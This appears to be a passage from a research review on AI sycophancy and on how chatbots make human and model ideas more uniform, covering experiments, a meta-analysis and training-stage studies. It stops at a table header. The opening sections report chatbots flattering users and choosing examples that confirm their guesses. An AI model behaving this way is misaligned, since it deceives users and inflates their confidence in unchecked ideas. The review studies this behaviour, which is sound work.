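A sycophantic AI can also influence users through their own ideas. The user supplies an idea, and the model returns it with praise, more detail and better wording, so it may look as if someone else has checked it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness could stop it from being sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". In these logs, 37.5% of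 the chatbots' messages described users or their ideas as having grand significance. The logs come from conversations that went badly wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational user can become overconfident this way. Their analysis uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing an example d:

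p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Suppose a chatbot has a secret rule for sequences of three numbers and gives 2-4-6 as its first example. The rule is "all even numbers", but the user guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Assume, for illustration, that 1,000 sequences fit the true rule, only 10 fit the guess, and the user considers both rules equally likely. The chatbot then offers 8-10-12. If it had picked at random from the sequences its rule allows, this example would have a 1 in 10 chance under the guess and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true rule, so the user should become 99% sure of the guess. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fits the guess, the user would have seen it under either rule, so it is not evidence for either one.

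Batista and Griffiths also calculate that if users pick their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, and the chatbot always picks examples that fit their guesses, the average probability that many users assign to each hypothesis does not change. Each person becomes surer of their own guess, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

They tested this number game with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants saw three sequences, including 2-4-6, and after each one stated their guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

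| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as misleading as the one designed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The choice of examples mattered more. But participants could not test their own sequences, which made them more dependent on the chatbot than most users are.

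Experiments on political opinions had similar results. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Some participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, others discussed it with one that challenged them, and a control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The affirming chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and people considered it unbiased. The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. One-sided facts drove the change in opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

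*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 participants. People who got sycophantic replies about personal conflicts were more convinced that they were in the right than people who got replies from a less agreeable AI. This comparison can't show whether people would have done better without AI.

### Evidence that ordinary chatbots can moderate people

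Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared chatbot users with people who had no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A more sycophantic version moderated choices less, but it didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot did.

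The chatbot probably helped because even a slanted reply contained something people hadn't considered. People became more confident, but their accuracy on questions with a correct answer also rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of their extra confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, some chatbots with special instructions affected political attitudes, but the standard ones did not.

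These results are good evidence against the claim that any agreeable chatbot makes people more extreme. They are weaker evidence about ideas people care about, because participants had only just read about each decision. Someone who has developed an idea for weeks may pay less attention to the arguments against it. Making people more moderate is also a form of influence, since they made different choices than they would have made alone.

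Knowing about sycophancy may help, at least in theory. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulations in which users who allowed for sycophancy fell into false beliefs much less often, though some still did. The simulated users adjusted correctly for each reply, which the people Naaman's group warned about a biased assistant apparently could not do.

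### Repeated exchanges

A small bias could grow if it passes back and forth between people and AI. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, with a slight bias towards "sad". An AI trained on such judgements learned a stronger version of the bias. New participants then made 300 judgements, and after each one they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They switched about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, and working with the biased AI increased their own bias.

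The loop in this experiment ran from one group of people through an AI to another group, whereas in a long conversation a person's own ideas go into the model and come back, and the model adapts its replies to them. Judging faces also gives people little to argue about. The experiment supports the idea that repeated exposure can strengthen a bias, but it doesn't show that a belief grows stronger every time a user discusses it with a chatbot.

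Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions on subjects the experimenters chose, so applying it to someone who develops research ideas with a model for months is an inference. Expertise might protect researchers, since some of Guo's participants said they deferred to the chatbot because they didn't know the subject. But a hunch about an untested method is usually less well supported than an opinion on the death penalty, and may be easier to change. The effect of one conversation may mostly fade, but someone who discusses the same idea with a model every day could renew the effect before it fades.

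Researchers can also run experiments, which give them evidence that a chatbot hasn't selected to please them. Experiments work best for narrow claims that researchers can test soon. A belief that a whole line of research is promising may go a year or more without a clear test.

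## Do people who use AI end up with more similar ideas?

If chatbots steer many users the same way, people who have never met can end up with the same plan. Researchers look for this by comparing the work of many people.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser set the pattern for these studies with *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, in which 293 people in Britain each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote alone. The others could press a button to get a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, some only once and others up to five times, and nearly nine in ten did. They couldn't paste the idea into their story or write their own prompt, because GPT-4 got the same one-line prompt for every story on a topic.

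Another 600 people each rated six of the stories before learning which writers had been offered AI ideas. They rated stories by writers who could get five AI ideas 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness, which included whether the story could become a book that a publisher would want. When writers could get only one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's vector with the average vector of all the other stories from the same group. The similarity score is the cosine between the two vectors, multiplied by 100. A high score means a story is typical of its group. The average score rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they could get five.

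The rise was less than one point out of 100, but the unaided writers' scores covered a range of only 8.1 points. It was therefore around a tenth of the distance between the most typical and the least typical unaided story. This comparison is rough, because two unusual stories are enough to widen a range.

The AI-assisted stories were also about 5% more similar to the AI idea their writer had seen than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. If GPT-4 gives different writers similar ideas, and each writer stays close to the idea they received, their stories will resemble each other. The fixed prompt may have increased this similarity, since writers who could make their own requests would probably have received more varied ideas.

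### Good for each writer, worse for the group

Stories can become more original and more alike at the same time because readers judge a story's originality against the stories they already know. If GPT-4 suggests to twelve writers that the sailors' island is really a sleeping animal, a reader who meets this twist once may well find it original. In the experiment, each reader saw only two stories per topic, so they had little chance to notice a recurring twist.

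The loss of variety matters most to someone who has to choose from all the ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publisher wants at least one hit. Ten people writing alone bring ten different ideas, each with a 5% chance of success, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Ten people using AI bring slightly better ideas, each with a 6% chance, but only four distinct ones. If copies of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one hit drops to 1 − 0.94⁴, or 22%. Each of the four ideas would need a 12% chance of success to match the 40%.

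Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. A writer whose AI-assisted stories get better reviews has a reason to keep using AI, even if books become more similar as a result. That reason would have to come from readers or editors, though, because writers who had AI help didn't rate their own stories as more novel.

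Some of the lost variety may not matter. With the AI's ideas, the least creative writers did as well as the most creative ones. If weak stories are weak in many different ways, improving them will make a collection more uniform without removing any good stories. Comparing only the best-rated stories from each group would show whether the good ones had also become more alike.

### Brainstorming with ChatGPT and with a deck of cards

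Each writer produced only one story, so Doshi and Hauser couldn't tell whether a person's own ideas also become more alike. Anderson and colleagues could test this because their participants each listed many ideas. Their analysis covered 33 people who used both ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version, from mid-2023) and the Oblique Strategies cards. Participants had eight minutes for each question, such as how to make a stuffed toy animal more fun to play with, or what would happen if a great fog hid everything but people's feet.

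The average distance between an idea and the centre of everyone's ideas was 0.28 with the cards and 0.24 with ChatGPT, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, which is close to what researchers usually call a medium effect. Anderson and colleagues found no difference within each person's own list, and people covered about 27% more categories of ideas with ChatGPT. People could see only their own lists, which would have seemed more varied than usual.

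Anderson and colleagues conclude that ideas converge because ChatGPT suggests similar things to different people, and that fixation plays little part. If users were fixating on the first suggestion, each person's own list should have become less varied, and the study did not detect this. The study is too small to rule out a modest amount of fixation, but it shows that a group's ideas can become less varied without any member seeming stuck.

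The cards repeat themselves too, because the deck is fairly small and never changes. Anderson and colleagues had therefore thought the cards might make people's ideas more alike than ChatGPT did. This didn't happen, and their explanation is that a card such as "Turn it upside down" isn't an answer. Two people who draw it still have to work out what it could mean for a stuffed toy, and they will probably come up with different things. ChatGPT's suggestions look finished, which leaves people less room to add something of their own.

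The evidence has three weak points. Nobody brainstormed without a tool, so the cards may have made people's ideas more varied, rather than ChatGPT making them more similar. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.07, so the true effect could be negligible. And when Anderson and colleagues counted the ideas that no other participant had, the gap between ChatGPT (0.74 on average) and the cards (0.97) was small enough to be due to chance.

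Other research suggests that the kind of model matters. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote short argumentative essays. The essays became more alike when people used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, but not when they used the original GPT-3. So sharing a language model makes people's writing more alike only if the model gives them similar suggestions, which instruction training seems to make more likely.

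### Which job the AI does

If shared suggestions make people's ideas more similar, ideas should converge when the AI supplies them and stay varied when it only helps with the rest of the work. The metaphor experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* fits this prediction. The AI either suggested a metaphor and a short explanation, or only helped explain a metaphor the person had thought of. The table shows how close the average metaphor was to the centre of its group, so a higher number means less variety.

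| What the AI did | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Helped explain the person's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The extra variety among non-native speakers mostly disappeared when the AI suggested metaphors. When it helped only with explanations, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

When the comparison includes the explanations as well as the metaphors, people who had help only with explaining also produced more uniform work than people without AI, and no less uniform work than people who had been given metaphors. The AI had not changed their ideas, but it had made their wording more alike. This is a problem for any study that compares whole texts, because an embedding can reflect shared style as well as shared ideas. It is probably less of a problem for Doshi and Hauser's experiment,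 since their writers couldn't paste in the AI's sentences.

In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors review four of their own studies, including two that varied what the AI did. One was modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Captions became more alike when people used AI to generate them, but stayed about as varied as human-only captions when people wrote their own and used AI to choose among them. In the other study, people wrote stories under several arrangements. The stories were most alike when the AI had creative control. When people came up with the ideas and the AI wrote the draft, the stories were nearly as varied as those written without AI.

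The remaining study in the review is harder to interpret because it compared a crowd without AI to a single person with it. Both proposed ways to reuse waste. The crowd's proposals, which included interlocking bricks made from foundry dust and waste plastic, were more novel, but the person with AI got higher ratings for overall quality. A crowd can draw on many people's experience, so it would probably have produced more unusual ideas than one person even if nobody had used AI. To isolate the AI's effect, a study would have to compare a crowd with AI to a crowd without it.

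### How large is the effect?

Any one of these experiments could be a fluke or depend on an unusual task, so de Rooij and Biskjaer combined many of them in a meta-analysis. Their 61 results came from only 19 studies. Results from the same study tend to resemble each other, so treating them as 61 separate experiments would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They therefore used a three-level model, which allows for differences both between results within a study and between studies.

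The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a combined effect of d = 0.334, meaning that average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that the effect exists only because journals prefer positive results.

If you picked one piece of work made with AI and one made without it at random, the piece made with AI would be the more typical of its own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. This assumes that the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. A difference this small would be hard to notice in a pile of a dozen proposals.

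De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments by task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the homogenizing effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences between the open tasks, writing and visual art.

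One explanation for the stronger effect on defined problems is that people rely more on a chatbot when they need a workable answer. Another is that these problems have fewer sensible answers, so two people who ask the same chatbot are more likely to get the same one. Research questions are also defined problems, closer to the public transport task than the paperclip task. If the pattern holds for them, the average across all tasks would understate the effect on research ideas, but this extrapolates from much simpler problems.

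De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that the effects are often subtle in single cases but may become meaningful at the scale at which people now use AI. As more people use AI, fewer are left to add variety without it, even if the effect on each user stays the same. Suppose that two people's ideas become more alike only when both use AI. If 10% of a field uses it, this applies to 1% of all pairs (0.1 × 0.1). If 80% use it, it applies to 64%. Variety could therefore fall only slightly while a tool is new, then quickly once most people have it.

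The experiments date from 2022 to early 2026, and many of the best-known ones used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The effect could be larger or smaller with the models people use now. Most of the studies were about text, so the result may not apply to tools for composing music, for example.

### An experiment in which AI ideas added variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues found the opposite in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024). Their 844 volunteers, many of them from a newsletter for creative professionals, submitted 3,414 creative uses for a tire, a shoe, a bottle, a table or a pair of pants. Before giving an idea, each person ranked a set of examples by creativity.

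Each person's randomly assigned group determined which examples they saw. In the control group, all six examples were ideas from the people who had done the task just before them. In the other groups, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5), and these were sometimes labelled as AI. Each new idea became an example for the next participants in the same group, and a new chain started after every 20 people.

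Ideas were more varied in the groups that saw many AI ideas than in the control group. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the difference was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. Seeing only a few AI ideas led to a much smaller increase, and only when those ideas were unlabeled. None of these conditions affected how creative the individual ideas were, according to a model trained to imitate human ratings.

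In the control group, people's ideas became more alike as the chain went on, because each person had just read what the previous ones wrote. When people also saw many AI examples, the ideas stayed about as varied as they were at the start, or became slightly more varied. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI's ideas interrupted the convergence by introducing something that wasn't already circulating in the group.

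These findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser compared people who got AI ideas with people who wrote alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared them with people who were copying, to some extent, from each other, and had no group that saw no examples. Their experiment therefore shows that AI ideas can be better for variety than repeated exposure to predecessors' ideas, but it can't show whether they are better than independent thinking.

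The participants also used the AI's ideas differently. They didn't ask ChatGPT for anything or develop its suggestions, and they submitted only one idea after reading several from different sources. Someone who brainstorms alone with a chatbot is closer to Doshi and Hauser's writers. But a research group that always discusses its plans among the same five people might be closer to the control group, and it could benefit from a few outside suggestions, even from a chatbot.

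### Outside the laboratory

Only a few studies in the meta-analysis compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Dolan reports that these showed a small but significant drop in variety. However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same years, such as changes in fashion or in who was publishing.

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that writing style is also becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. They argue that style is tied to thought, so a loss of variety in how people write may mean some loss of variety in how they think. The metaphor experiment is a reason for caution about this argument, because people who had help only with explanations still had varied ideas. Scientists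 can likewise describe different discoveries in similar prose.

The largest study looks at what scientists work on rather than how they write. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They trained BERT, a language model, to identify which papers used AI based on their titles and abstracts. It found 310,957 (0.75%) and agreed well with experts who labelled a sample by hand.

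Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To compare how much ground the papers covered, the team turned them into vectors, drew batches of papers with and without AI, and measured how widely each batch spread. The typical batch of AI papers was 4.63% narrower. AI batches were also narrower in each of the six disciplines and in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields.

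This resembles Doshi and Hauser's result, with benefits for each scientist and a loss for science as a whole, but "AI" means something different here. Most of the period predates chatbots, and the most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique for summarising data. These tools analyse measurements and don't suggest what to study, so they can't narrow science by giving everyone the same idea. Hao and colleagues call their results for the years since ChatGPT preliminary, though they show the same pattern.

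The most likely cause is the supply of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and that a topic's original popularity, impact and funding made almost no difference. Scientists need thousands of examples to train a neural network, and there may be none for a question about the origin of a natural phenomenon. If scientists are drawn to topics where their tools work, research will cluster there even if no two of them ever receive the same suggestion.

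Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Researchers who already worked on data-rich topics had more reason to adopt AI, so their papers might have been just as narrow without it. Papers that share a method may also look alike simply because their abstracts contain the same technical terms. One could check this by measuring batches of papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy. If those were also about 5% narrower than average, the result would have little to do with AI.

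The paper's comparison shows that AI papers cover less ground than other papers do. That isn't enough to support the summary's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the rest could easily have kept the total range of topics in science as wide as before.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI. They write that popular research topics become "lonely crowds", with less interaction among the papers. Papers that didn't cite each other were usually further apart in subject than papers that did, but the closest pairs of all also didn't cite each other, which suggests that some scientists do nearly the same work without knowing it. That resembles two people getting the same plan from a chatbot, though here the scientists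 could both have got the idea from a famous paper.

A more recent analysis, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), finds that research using AI tends to score higher on two measures of novelty and to get more citations in both the short and the long run. Work that adapts AI to the needs of a field does particularly well on novelty and citations. These results can be consistent with the findings of Hao and colleagues, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers together cover a smaller area. The link is also a correlation, and adventurous scientists may have been quicker to try AI.

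We can't learn much about brainstorming from either analysis, because conversations with a chatbot leave almost no trace in the published record. A biologist who gets a research question from ChatGPT and answers it with a microscope will probably count as someone who didn't use AI. As chatbots spread, more of the papers in the comparison group may come from such conversations, which would hide any narrowing they cause. A better study would randomly assign research groups to plan their next projects with or without a chatbot, then compare the questions they chose.

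## Do language models keep offering the same ideas?

Anderson and colleagues thought the ChatGPT users in their study had similar ideas because ChatGPT gave everyone similar suggestions. If so, people might get more varied ideas by asking again, rewording the request or switching to another company's model. Researchers have tested all three methods on models working without people.

### The Artificial Hivemind

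For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with a chatbot. About 15% asked for brainstorming or ideas. The researchers picked 100 questions and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Their main results cover 25 of those models.

When a model answered the same question 50 times, its answers were usually similar, even though the words were sampled with a good deal of randomness. The average embedding similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8 for 79% of the pairs of model and question. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

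Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and success.

For each question, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if each model's ideas were distinct from the others'.

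In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers, they saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They call the overall pattern the "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that combining several models may not increase variety. They also tried min-p, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety, but 61.2% of the similarity scores between answers were still above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models.

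### What a similarity of 0.8 means

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) agree that models repeat themselves but dispute how much the earlier paper shows. They had 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 750 answers to the request about time. Another model then labelled what each answer compared time to.

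A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many other comparisons, such as glaciers and candles, were rarer still. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

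One dominant metaphor is hardly more reassuring than two, but whether rarer ones also appear affects what can be done about the repetition. If models could produce only two metaphors, developers would have to retrain them to get a third. If rarer ones already appear occasionally, users may be able to get more of them by changing the request.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe this variety with an effective number of ideas. It is based on Shannon entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable the next answer is:

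H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that contain idea i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The effective number is exp(H). If ten ideas are equally common, the effective number is 10. If one idea has a share of 0.9 and another has 0.1, then H = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and exp(0.325) is about 1.4, so the answers are not much more varied than if there were only one idea.

Very different sets of ideas can have the same effective number. One idea with a share of 80% and twenty ideas with 1% each give an effective number of 3.0, the same as three equally common ideas, so it helps to know the share of the most common idea too. For the time metaphors, the effective number was 6.2, but this included 132 answers that listed several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, it was 1.9, and 85% of them used a river. At that rate, two people who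 each got one such answer from a randomly chosen model would both get a river about 72% of the time (0.85²).

Time is an extreme case, though. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, such as friendship and food, and the metaphors for most of those topics were more varied.

Their other main objection is to the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common anyway. A metaphor about a river and one about a thief who steals hours express different ideas, but both are short pieces of writing about time. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same question with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs passed 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. So a score above 0.8 doesn't show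 that two answers contain the same idea.

Some repetition remains after this correction, since the original study's 61.2% is still 1.9 to 3.1 times the share for different ideas. That ratio is rough because Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs but may have calculated it from each question's average similarity, as they did for the 79%. Averages vary less than single pairs, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

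The 50 most similar answers came from about eight models, which is also hard to interpret. If similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer, they would have come from about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people.

Neither study compared the models with people. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

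### Comparing models with people

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) does compare models with people, though on different tasks. According to their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. For the main comparison, they used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity.

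The table shows the average distance between two participants' answers, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity. A higher number means more variety.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of words, each prompted by the one before | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

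The differences are very large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. But the models scored about as well as people on individual originality, slightly higher on two tests and lower on the word chain. Someone who saw only one model's list of uses for a fork would have no reason to think it unoriginal.

Wenger and Kenett checked whether format made the models' answers look alike by comparing only single-word uses. The models' answers were still less varied than people's (0.708 against 0.850), which the researchers take as evidence that the answers are similar in content. But the gap was half as large as before, so format may explain part of the original difference.

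Switching to another company's model didn't seem to add much variety. Answers from different versions of Meta's Llama had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for answers from different companies' models. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

These results describe what models offer by default. Every model received the same short instructions, with no information about who was asking, whereas the 102 people each brought their own experience. A user who tells a chatbot about their problem will probably get suggestions that are less standard. This may be one reason de Rooij and Biskjaer found only a small effect among people who work with AI. People also choose among the suggestions and add their own ideas.

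### Why models from different companies agree

One possible cause is that models learn from much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large web collections such as Common Crawl, along with similar designs and training methods. Some developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which could pass on a preference for certain phrases or ideas. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and model-written text as possible explanations, but couldn't test either because companies keep their training details private.

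Shared training data could explain why different models offer the same ideas most often. It explains less well why they offer almost nothing else, which many researchers attribute to later training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train it on example answers to instructions, and after that on people's preferences between answers.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the narrowing comes from people's preference for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Typicality was measured by the probability a base model assigned to the text. This is good evidence that typical answers get higher ratings, but equally correct answers can differ in other ways, and the more typical one may also be clearer.

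*Verbalized Sampling* includes a formula for what this preference does to a model. Among answers that are equally good, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

p(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer y, α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely.

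Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. If γ is 3, cubing these shares and rescaling to total 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of ideas falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though no rater thought a river was the best metaphor.

Automatic graders could have a similar effect. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model consistently scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer even though the others are just as good.

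### What base models already do

Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because much of the repetition appears before it. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two families of open models after each stage of training. The answers were already very similar once the models had learned to follow instructions, and later stages made them only slightly more so.

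Fortier and colleagues tested whether instruction training creates favourites or brings out existing ones. They trained a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still had a clear favourite comparison for four of those topics, including time.

The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When they added the model's existing favourite, that metaphor's share rose to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic. When they added one about an unlikely food, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't pick it up and mostly kept to its old favourites. The model picked up the food metaphor for time only after the researchers had repeated it about five to seven times.

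The base models gave varied answers when asked only to complete a sentence, comparing time to things like a rubber band or a worm. But when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the sentence, Llama chose a river in 87% of its answers. Two other base models, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, chose a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the repetition is already latent in base models. The results support this for metaphors, but they also show that a base model can be quite varied until something makes it answer like an assistant. Some base models may have learned this behaviour from chatbot answers in their training data, which Fortier and colleagues suggest could be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others. The three models had the same most common metaphor for doubt (a shadow) and for language (a bridge), but not for time.

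Later training still has a large effect on how much variety survives. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of Olmo 3 trained from the same base model. Two versions that went through the usual stages of learning from example answers, preferences and rewards kept 34% and 38% of the base model's variety across 15 kinds of task. Versions that learned only from rewards kept 93% on average.

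The choice of training examples mattered too. One version learned from about 2.3 million answers written by just two other models, and lost 62% of its variety at that stage. It recovered a good part of that variety when developers trained it further on examples from more sources. This gives some reason to doubt Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that more varied examples might not help, though any further training might have had the same effect.

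The two studies fit together fairly well if base models already produce some ideas more often than others and later training determines how much those ideas dominate. Some of the decline in variety is also harmless. On tasks with answers that a program could check, Karouzos and colleagues found that part of the decline came from models making fewer distinct mistakes. On one set of programming problems, this explained more than half of the decline.

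### Asking for more variety

A model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to list many others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes this mismatch to training on instructions. Such a model might correctly list the possible results of a random draw and their probabilities, then choose the same result every time it makes the draw. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes related research in which the problem got worse with every stage of later training.

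Zhang and colleagues propose a method called verbalized sampling, which uses a model's ability to describe a range of answers. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In one example, five separate requests all produced a joke about coffee getting mugged, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produced five different ones. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time.

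The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for many answers at once. That is convenient for users, because "give me twenty ideas" is easy to remember.

Rewording a request has less certain benefits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling images or asking it to avoid what most models would write. All five made the embeddings more varied. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%.

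However, the effective number of ideas only rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the number of answers the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The strongest evidence for this remedy therefore comes from embeddings, the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise in the rest of their paper. They also didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

Wenger and Kenett modestly increased the variety between models by telling them to be as original and bold as possible and promising them $200 for the best score. On the test about everyday objects, variety rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also increased variety slightly, to 0.492.

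When Carichon and colleagues used prompts to make individual ideas more original, the ideas from different models remained similar, with a strong emphasis on digital technology. A librarian who asks a second chatbot how to attract teenagers may well get another suggestion for an app.

These methods may help one person more than a group, because each person's list could become more varied and still nearly match everyone else's. To test whether a prompt helps a group, researchers would have to compare the lists that many people got with the same prompt, and preferably the ideas they chose from those lists.

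### When sameness is a fault

Some questions, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, should get the same answer every time. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) therefore sort requests into eight types by what would make two answers meaningfully different.

| Type of request | Example | Useful difference |
|---|---|---|
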